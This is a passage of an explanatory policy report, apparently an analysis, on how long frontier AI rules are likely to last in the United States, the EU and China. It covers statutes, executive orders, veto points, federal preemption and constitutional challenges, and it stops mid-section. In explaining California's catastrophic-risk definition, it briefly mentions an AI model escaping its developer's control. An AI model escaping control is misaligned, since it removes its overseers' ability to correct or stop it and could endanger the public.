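# How durable are the rules on frontier AI in the United States, the European Union and China?

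## Which frontier AI rules exist, and what would it mean for them to last?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them, setting a number of arithmetic operations above which the rules apply. Almost all the rules written for frontier models date from 2023 or later. Some are statutes that carry fines, others are presidential orders or ministry regulations, and one is a list of promises that six companies signed at the White House. Governments have already rewritten or postponed several of them, and the US Congress has considered overriding the state laws altogether. How long the rules will last is uncertain and differs a good deal between the United States, the European Union and China.

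### What binds frontier developers today

California passed the first American statute aimed at frontier models, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but the heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). Each large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risk and responds to the results. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys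 more than $1 billion of property, for instance because a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report with each new model. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect.

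New York's RAISE Act uses California's definitions almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, then signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and its duties start on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the law and may add its own reporting requirements. The Act has no whistleblower section.

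Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to the law firm Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same deadline and scale of fines as New York's law and protects whistleblowers. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states does. The whistleblower duties and a filing with the state begin on 1 January 2027, and the frameworks and audits a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The same summary describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models across the country.

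The federal government has no comparable statute. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A further order, on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The order does not authorize new mandatory licensing (DLA Piper, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans in August to publish the framework.

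On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies' promises include internal controls and outside audits. Trump described the Accord as "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but its steps are voluntary.

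The EU AI Act of 2024 applies directly in every member state and covers much more than frontier models. Its rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of these models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU regime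 covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

China has no single AI law. Its nearest equivalent is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies. The Measures are a departmental rule, which is binding but ranks below laws and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. They apply to services offered to the public, regardless of how much computing power went into them. Providers are responsible for the content their systems produce and for the lawfulness of their training data. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Many of the penalties come from statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. The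 Measures have no equivalent to California's catastrophic-risk framework, so comparing China's rules with those elsewhere partly means comparing rules on different subjects.

### Preemption, moratorium, floor and ceiling

Whether the American state laws survive depends above all on federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. For example, Congress barred states from requiring a nutrition label that differs from the federal one. States can preempt local rules in the same way, as SB 53 does for rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

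A moratorium bans states, for a set time, from making or enforcing certain laws. It can leave a subject with no rule at all, and a temporary ban can become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, and it renewed the ban several times before making it permanent in 2016. It did not replace the state taxes with a federal one.

When Congress writes a federal rule, it can make the rule a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor. Many states require employers to pay more, but none can let covered employers pay less. The health warning on a cigarette pack is a ceiling, because states may not require additional warnings on the pack.

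Congress has considered two proposals to apply these tools to AI but has enacted neither. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft of 2026, is narrower. It would impose federal duties similar to those of the three states and bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. During those years the federal duties would be a ceiling; afterwards the states could legislate again unless Congress extended the ban.

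State legislators wrote their laws with possible federal action in mind. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states also let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that state officials have approved. In Illinois, that rule must also require independent audits. A federal law that set minimum standards would leave the state laws largely intact, but one that barred states from requiring more would override most of their provisions.

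### What it means for a rule to last

Durability has two parts, and a rule can have one without the other. Formal durability means a rule stays on the books with its main duties unchanged. Practical durability means someone applies and enforces the rule, and it still fits the technology.

SB 53 could stay in force while the limits it places on developers weaken. Each large developer writes its own framework and may rewrite it, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a company could lower its own standards without any change to the statute. The threshold of 10^26 operations could also become outdated. As developers use more computing power for training, a fixed number covers models well behind the frontier, and it misses any dangerous model trained with less. The legislature foresaw this and told the state's Department of Technology to review the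 definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the department can only recommend changes. The Accord, by contrast, is not law, but the companies might keep to it for years.

A rule can fail in five ways. The simplest is repeal. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. A higher authority can also override a rule, leaving its text in place but without legal effect, as a federal law barring stricter state rules would do to California's SB 53.

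Delay pushes back the date on which duties begin. New York's original act was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, in March 2026, but the amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law, postponed the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" AI systems when its AI part amended the act in July 2026. Dilution is harder to spot because the rule stays in force while its duties are weakened, for example by a longer reporting deadline or a narrower definition of an incident.

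The last of the five is non-enforcement, which outsiders have trouble detecting because a year without enforcement actions can mean that companies are complying or that nobody is checking. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 while investigating incidents involving the company's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 15 November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports a claim of public nuisance. The suit is good evidence that the state will take a frontier developer to court,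 but much weaker evidence that it will enforce SB 53 in particular, because a public nuisance claim doesn't depend on an AI statute.

A sixth outcome is that a stricter rule replaces the existing one, which is not a failure. A bill before the New York State Senate would order the state's new AI office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by 1 July 2028. Developers now decide for themselves what their frameworks promise. If the bill passed, that arrangement would end, and a count of surviving rules would make New York look like a place where AI rules do not last. The same count would give a perfect score to a state that kept a weak law unchanged and never enforced it.

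Tracking each duty therefore makes more sense than tracking each document. New York's amendment repealed the whole original article and replaced it with a new one, so a count of documents alone would record the RAISE Act as repealed. The Great American AI Act would also need to be assessed duty by duty, because its effects would be mixed. It would formally override the state laws. It would also dilute one duty, by lengthening the reporting deadline for developers in New York and Illinois from 72 hours to 15 days, and require independent reviews every six months, which is stricter than anything now in force.

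The table gives the position on 5 December 2026. The last column is a judgement about which threat is the most serious.

| Regime | Instrument | Duties began to apply | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 (statute) | 1 January 2026 | Override by a federal ceiling or moratorium |
| New York | RAISE Act (statute, amended March 2026) | Not yet; start on 1 January 2027 | Override, possibly within months of the start |
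| Illinois | SB 315 (statute) | Not yet; first duties on 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028 | Override before the audits begin |
| US executive orders | Orders of 11 December 2025 and 2 June 2026 | No binding duties on developers | Repeal by this president or the next |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment by six companies | Signed 29 September 2026; no legal duties | Companies stop complying, at no legal cost |
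| European Union | AI Act, GPAI duties (regulation) | 2 August 2025; Commission fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Weak enforcement, or dilution in a later amendment |
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI (departmental rule), backed by statutes | 15 August 2023 | Rewriting by the issuing ministries, with no vote in the legislature |

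## How easily can each kind of legal instrument be reversed?

Who can undo a rule depends largely on its legal form. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, while repealing a federal statute normally requires the agreement of the House of Representatives, 60 of the 100 senators and the president. Political scientists use the term "veto point" for each person or body that must agree to a change, and many treat the number of veto points as a rough measure of how hard a rule is to reverse. Veto points are easy to count for the rules on frontier AI, but it is less clear how well their number predicts whether a rule will last.

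### American orders, rules and statutes

A president can reverse an executive order without anyone else's approval. Sharece Thrower, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, notes in an essay on the blog Notice & Comment that a president can amend or revoke an earlier order by issuing a new one, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. Congress does not vote on the change, and the public has no right to comment on it. Courts can also undo orders, as Thrower wrote in *Trump's executive orders can make change* (2025).

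Binding rules that federal agencies write under powers given by Congress are harder to withdraw. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to issue one. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then publishes a final decision with its reasons, a process that often takes a year or more. Anyone the repeal harms can sue. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's attempt to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not justified the change.

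Congress can overturn a recent rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Both houses can strike down a rule by simple majority if they act within about 60 working days of receiving it and the president signs. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes it. Congress used this power once before 2017 and 16 times in 2017 and 2018, mostly against rules from the last months of the Obama administration. If a future AI statute left its details to an agency, Congress could strike down the agency's rules in this way.

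A federal statute needs a majority in each house of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Opponents in the Senate can also filibuster a bill, prolonging debate indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end it. The main exception is budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills on taxes and spending that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Senators can challenge any provision in such a bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and if the challenge succeeds, keeping the provision takes 60 votes.

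In California, the state Assembly, the state Senate and the governor must agree to repeal a statute, unless two-thirds of each house votes to override the governor's veto. The legislature has no filibuster, so 41 of the 80 Assembly members and 21 of the 40 senators can send a repeal of SB 53 to the governor. Voters can also repeal a statute through a ballot initiative. Congress could override SB 53 without California's consent, though this would normally take 60 votes in the U.S. Senate. The New York and Illinois laws are also open to both state repeal and federal override.

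### The EU's regulation and the acts beneath it

The AI Act is an EU regulation, and amending or repealing it takes three institutions. Only the European Commission can propose the change. The Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, can alter the proposal, but it becomes law only if both agree on a common text, as the political scientist Thomas Laloux explains. They usually settle that text in "trilogues", informal closed meetings with the Commission.

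The European Parliament decides on amendments by majority. The Council needs the support of 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking an amendment normally takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together hold nearly half of the population but would still need a fourth state to block one.

Some important details of the AI Act can change without this procedure. The Act allows the Commission to amend or supplement specified parts of the law through delegated acts. One of those parts is the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. A delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. Objecting takes a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. Changing California's threshold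 takes a new statute. The Commission could use its power to keep the EU threshold current, or to raise it enough to exempt most of today's models.

The Commission can issue or change guidelines, which explain how it reads the law, without the consent of the other EU institutions. Guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means. But they show companies what the Commission intends to enforce, so a narrower guideline could shrink a duty in practice without any change to the regulation.

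### China's hierarchy of rules

In China, laws rank just below the constitution. The National People's Congress meets once a year and passes the "basic" ones. Its Standing Committee, with about 170 members, meets roughly every two months and passes or amends the rest. The committee normally considers a new bill three times but can approve an uncontroversial amendment sooner. Passage in either body takes a majority of all its members. Bills very rarely fail, although an amendment to the Highway Law fell one vote short in the Standing Committee in 1999 and passed later that year. The Communist Party leadership's approval matters more than the vote, and major legislation gets it beforehand.

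China's State Council can adopt or repeal its own regulations with the premier's signature and no legislative vote. Ministries can rewrite their own departmental rules, and the State Council can also change or cancel those rules on its own. Seven bodies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI, so in principle seven would sign a new version. The first version still took only about three months, from the Cyberspace Administration's draft in April 2023 to the final text in July.

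Technical standards rank lowest. A technical committee drafted China's recommended national standard on security for generative AI services, and the state's standards authorities published it and can replace it with a new edition. Companies have no general legal duty to follow a recommended standard, but they have good reason to do so when a regulator that must assess their service can use the standard to judge it.

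The table shows how each instrument can be formally reversed. It leaves out courts, which can strike down most of the American and European instruments, and higher authorities that can override a rule. The last column shows who could leave the rule unenforced without repealing it.

| Instrument | Who must agree to undo it | Veto points | Who could leave it unenforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | President | 1 | President, agency heads |
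| US agency rule | Issuing agency, after public comment | 1 | Issuing agency |
| US federal statute | House, Senate (normally 60 votes), president | 3, or 2 if Congress overrides a veto | The agency in charge |
| California statute | Assembly, Senate, governor | 3, or 2 if the legislature overrides a veto | For SB 53, the Attorney General |
| EU regulation | Commission, Parliament, Council | 3 | For GPAI duties, the Commission |
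| Commission delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 1, plus 2 that can block | For GPAI duties, the Commission |
| Commission guideline | Commission | 1 | Not binding |
| Chinese law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | 1 | Ministries and local authorities |
| State Council regulation | State Council | 1 | Ministries and local authorities |
| Chinese departmental rule | Issuing ministries | 1, or 7 for the Interim Measures | Issuing ministries and their local offices |
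| Non-binding standard | The body that published it | 1 | Not binding |

### How long orders and laws have lasted

Most executive orders are not short-lived, so their durability must depend on more than the number of veto points. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) studied orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an order still in force will end in a given year and how that chance varies with circumstances. The results supported a theory in which an order's lifespan depends on its features and on the political climate it later faces.

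The details of Thrower's results are fragile. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky repeated her analysis and found errors in the data, including 65 revocations attributed to the wrong president. Correcting the errors left the results much the same, but changing the control variables altered them. Depending on the controls, most of the political factors could have a positive effect, a negative effect or none. The most robust factor was disagreement between the president who issued an order and later presidents. Lowande and Poznansky also found that a single order, which Reagan signed in 1986, accounted for over 360 revocations, about 23% of those in Thrower's data. The White House described the cancelled orders as obsolete or inactive, so a good part of what looks like policy reversal in the data is the removal of orders no longer in use.

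Lowande and Poznansky then extended the records to early 2021 and analyzed them differently. Presidents had revoked about 1,600 of roughly 6,500 orders, or one in four. The chance that an order would be gone by the end of the next full presidential term was only 11%, and it rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party. The kind of order mattered more. Presidents had revoked 30% of the orders that set policy or procedure, compared with 21% of those that moved, released or assigned government property or staff. Reversing the second kind often achieves little. Obama's 2015 order recalled some military equipment, such as grenade launchers and tracked armored vehicles, from local police forces. By the time Trump revoked it in 2017, the Defense Department had scrapped much of the equipment, and the revocation had no practical effect on what the police received.

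Those averages overstate how durable AI orders are. Many of the 6,500 orders dealt with minor matters that no successor had a reason to touch, whereas administrations now openly conflict over AI policy. The two current AI orders also mostly direct agencies to write, negotiate and sue, and a new president could tell them to stop. But if the Justice Department persuaded a court that a state AI law was unconstitutional, revoking the order behind the lawsuit would not restore the law. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a formal model in which an order can also outlast the president who issued it by strengthening the interest groups that support the policy.

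A statute's durability depends mainly on whether legislators later amend it. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examined which major US laws Congress later amended. Laws made by diverse coalitions proved less durable than those made by strong, unified ones, and both divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of enactment affected the odds of amendment. A report on their follow-up project, available in the grants database Grantome, also found that Congress amends laws passed under divided government sooner.

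Executive orders show the reverse pattern. Lowande and Poznansky found that orders signed under unified government were about 3 percentage points more likely to be revoked in the next full term than those signed under divided government. Thrower's explanation is that a president who faces a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders, which successors are more willing to leave alone. A statute passed under divided government is a bargain between rivals, and either side may reopen it when its position improves. On this evidence, a federal AI law negotiated between a president of one party and a Congress of the other would be a likely candidate for early amendment. The amendment could strengthen or weaken the law, as Maltzman and Shipan's measure counts both kinds of change.

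Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked the spending of US federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 in *After Enactment* (2010). They found that Congress was more likely to cut or end a programme when its own partisan makeup had moved away from that of the Congress that created the programme. This finding applies only partly to frontier AI laws, which impose duties on companies and cost governments little, so a new majority has no large budget line to cut. But the offices that enforce these laws need money every year.

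Outright repeal is much rarer than amendment. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* found 89 major statutory repeals between 1877 and 2012, about two every three years. *Undoing Past Policies* describes a study by Ragusa and Nate Birkhead that sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Ragusa attributes this partly to bargaining. The drafters of a new law can change its terms and trade favors until they have a majority, but a repeal offers only one alternative, the policy that existed before. Unified control of government only weakly predicted whether repeals succeeded. Success depended more on whether the majority party was cohesive and had recently returned to power after a long absence.

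In the same research project, the risk of repeal for landmark federal laws rose for about ten years after enactment and then declined steadily, according to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"*. The oldest state frontier law, California's SB 53, was signed in 2025, so its risk would peak in the mid-2030s if state laws followed the same pattern. The analogy is loose because the study covers Congress, where the 60-vote requirement slows legislation, and California has no such requirement.

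A law can stay in force but lose important provisions. Opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, spent years trying and failing to repeal all of it. But Congress and the courts have repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some of which never took effect, often with little public notice (Scheffler, 2024). Similarly, though on a smaller scale, New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act before any of its duties began.

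European evidence is thinner. *EU law revisions and legislative drift* (Borghetto and Mäder, 2014) traced the revisions of 158 major EU acts between 1958 and 2003. Major revisions were more likely when decision-makers' preferences had shifted since the act passed. The Council had at most 15 members in that period, before the large enlargement of 2004, so the size of the effect may be different today. The direction of the effect seems plausible for the AI Act, whose Digital Omnibus amendments became law two years after the original act and about eight months after they were proposed. None of these studies covers China.

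### Where the count misleads

Democrats hold all three veto points in California, the two houses of the legislature and the governorship, so the party's leaders would face few formal obstacles if they agreed to weaken SB 53. They do not always agree on AI legislation. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter frontier AI bill that the Democratic legislature had passed.

Veto points also protect whatever rule is in place, including the absence of one, as Matthew Stephenson of Harvard Law School argues in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?* (2013). The Senate's 60-vote requirement would make a federal AI safety law hard to repeal, but it is also one reason no such law exists. In the EU, the Omnibus has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, and bringing the dates forward again would take a new proposal from the Commission and the consent of the Parliament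 and the Council. Similarly, if Congress banned state AI laws with no end date, 41 senators could keep the ban in place indefinitely, even after majorities in both houses had turned against it. Under the three-year limit in the Great American AI Act, supporters of the ban would instead need to win a vote to keep it.

In Stephenson's formal model, one party wants a law that benefits it and harms a rival. It can soften the law to reduce the rival's losses, giving up some of its own benefit. Where power is concentrated and the next government could easily repeal the law, softening it is worthwhile as insurance against repeal. Where power is divided, repeal is harder, so the party has less reason to compromise in the rare periods when it controls every veto point. More veto points can therefore produce long periods of inactivity, broken by bursts of one-sided legislation. The model has not been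 tested against data and leaves out much of real politics, but it is a reason to doubt that a system with many veto points will produce AI rules that are moderate as well as lasting.

Legislators can also get around a veto point, and the most familiar way is reconciliation. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate struck out in July 2025 was part of a reconciliation bill, so it would have needed only a simple majority to survive. In 2017 Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, but they used the same procedure to pass a tax bill that cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero. These opportunities are limited. Over 30 years, majority parties in Congress clearly succeeded on only 10 of their 254 stated priorities without support from the minority party, according to Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules?*.

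Another route is to attach a provision to a bill that Congress cannot easily refuse to pass, such as one that funds the government or authorizes defense spending. The bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, but the provision rarely gets a separate vote, so a senator who dislikes it must accept it or hold up the whole bill. Since 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department, through spending bills, from using its funds to interfere with state medical marijuana programs, without repealing the federal ban on the drug.

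A Senate majority can sometimes get around the 60-vote requirement that applies to most legislation. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel federal waivers that allowed California to set stricter emission standards for cars and trucks. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, had concluded that the waivers were not rules and that the act did not cover them, but the Senate went ahead by simple majority. Congress could not use the same maneuver against SB 53, which does not depend on a federal waiver. Still, the episode suggests that the 60-vote requirement holds only as long as the majority is willing to respect it. A simple majority has already removed the requirement for judges and other nominees, and could do so for legislation.

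The most serious gap in the count is that a rule can stop working without a vote. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The department promised a formal repeal later, but the rule had no practical force from that day. Courts rarely interfere with such choices, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that they generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. In the EU, too, amending the GPAI duties takes three institutions, but the Commission alone decides whether to enforce them.

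Some laws expire on their own. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyberattacks, had broad support in both parties, but it lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. Congress revived it six weeks later, in November.

Doubt about whether a law will last can also weaken it. Maltzman and Shipan argue in a project proposal on Grantome that companies have little reason to invest in complying with a law they expect Congress to rescind or revise. Developers are deciding how much to spend on complying with the New York and Illinois laws while Congress considers a draft bill that would override both.

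## Can a president override state AI laws without Congress?

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but can tell federal lawyers to sue the state, tell agencies to withhold grants, and ask regulators to argue that federal law already overrides the state's. Executive Order 14365, Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, uses all of these methods. The only state AI law that the order criticized was Colorado's, which the state's own legislature repealed before any court had decided whether it was constitutional.

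### What the order set in motion

The administration argues that fifty different sets of rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups, while the country is in a race with its adversaries. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), it also accuses states of forcing ideological bias into AI models and of regulating beyond their borders. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a tracking firm that S&P Global cites. House Republicans made a case similar to the administration's in a letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans. They warned of ceding AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party and argued that existing general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks.

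The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The Justice Department did so on 9 January 2026, a day early, but the other agencies were late. The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and a document barring the listed states from part of the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for high-speed internet networks. Both were overdue in late April (Axios, *Trump's missed AI deadlines*, 2026) and still unpublished in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors free enterprise.

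The missing list has also delayed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has 90 days after Commerce publishes it to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had until 11 March to explain when its statute overrides state AI laws. It published a proposal in July but appears not to have issued a final version.

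The order also called for a recommendation to Congress on a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. The White House published the recommendation on 20 March, according to Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* (2026). Axios described the four-page document as closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Under the order, the recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing infrastructure and data centers, or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. There is no such exemption for frontier safety laws. The exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so the Task Force can still sue over a child safety law.

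| Lever | Due | Legal theory | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | State laws violate the Constitution or conflict with federal law | Created 9 January; the Justice Department has since backed xAI in two lawsuits against states |
| Commerce list of "onerous" laws | 11 March 2026 | None; the list has no legal effect | Not published by June 2026 |
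| BEAD conditions | 11 March 2026 | Conditions on federal grants | Not published by June 2026 |
| FCC disclosure standard | Proceeding to open within 90 days of the Commerce list | Agency preemption | Clock not started by June 2026 |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | State laws that require deception conflict with the FTC Act | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Recommendation to Congress | No date | Congress's own power to preempt | Published 20 March 2026 |

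### Why the order has no force of its own

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Agency regulations share that rank when Congress has given the agency power to write them. An executive order shares it only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld presidential orders that suspended lawsuits against Iran in American courts, partly because Congress had granted emergency powers over foreign assets and had long accepted presidents' settling claims against foreign governments. President George W. Bush later told state courts to reconsider the convictions of some Mexican nationals to comply with an international judgment, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Court held that he could not displace Texas's procedural rules without Congress.

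No statute gives the president power to override state AI laws, and Order 14365 does not cite one. It tells agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that ignored SB 53 could not use the order as a defense. The Commerce list would not change the law either. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* advised companies to keep complying with state laws, because blocking one requires a court injunction, which could take months or years.

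Supporters and opponents of the order partly address different questions. In Governing, a magazine about state and local government, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that Congress's failure to act gives no state the authority to act in its place. Brianna Titone, a Colorado state representative, replies in the same article that only Congress can preempt state laws. Both could be right, because a court can strike down a law that exceeds a state's powers, but the president cannot.

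### Interstate commerce after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this also limits the states, even where Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states. Courts can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, a test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*.

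The order relies on this doctrine when it says state laws regulate beyond state borders. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. The state imports almost all its pork, so the costs fell mostly on farms elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule, and the Court dismissed the producers' case by five votes to four. But six justices indicated that the *Pike* test survives, so courts can still strike down a law that treats local and outside companies alike.

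SB 53 does well on most of these tests. It treats Californian and other developers alike, and most of the companies it covers have headquarters or major offices in California, so its costs fall heavily on the state's own industry. It sets no rules for how to train a model. State requirements do differ, but a developer that meets the shortest reporting deadline meets the others too, and courts usually treat such differences as a compliance cost rather than a conflict between laws.

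The act is more open to challenge when applied to companies outside California. The state's pork law applied to meat sold in California, whereas SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it trains and doesn't mention any connection to the state. If a developer based in Texas used a powerful model only inside its own company, the act would still require it to give California a summary of the risks. A court could find that this reaches too far and narrow the act for such cases, while leaving it in force for companies based in California.

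### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The order requires the Commerce Department to list state laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to "disclose or report information." SB 53 consists largely of duties to disclose and report, so a First Amendment challenge is the most serious constitutional threat to it.

The outcome depends mainly on which test a court applies. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, a government can require businesses to state purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Other laws that dictate what someone must say usually face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California applied the stricter test to two of the state's technology laws.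 It ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. It also ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess how their products might expose children to harmful content, because this made companies give opinions on a contested subject.

SB 53's frontier framework requirement is its provision most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because a developer must publish its view of which capabilities would be dangerous and what it would do about them. A challenger would argue that catastrophic risk from AI is as contested as harmful content. California could reply that the two 2024 laws pushed companies to judge other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns physical harm and requires a developer to describe its own safety procedures. The developer also decides what goes in the framework, and several companies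 published such documents before any law required them. California's argument looks stronger, but it could still lose, given the appeals court's recent record.

The other duties are less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Companies send incident reports and risk summaries to a state emergency office, much as chemical plants and airlines report accidents to their regulators. The whistleblower rules govern how employers treat their staff, not speech. A court could strike down the framework duty and leave the rest, since judges normally remove only the unconstitutional part of a law if the remainder can work alone.

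In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, but it gives some indication of how judges see such laws, because AB 2013 is the law most similar to SB 53 that anyone has challenged in court.

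### Conditions on broadband money

Congress can attach conditions to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and not be coercive. In 2012 the Court found coercion for the first time, in an Affordable Care Act provision that could have taken away all of a state's existing federal Medicaid funding, which made up over 10% of the average state's budget.

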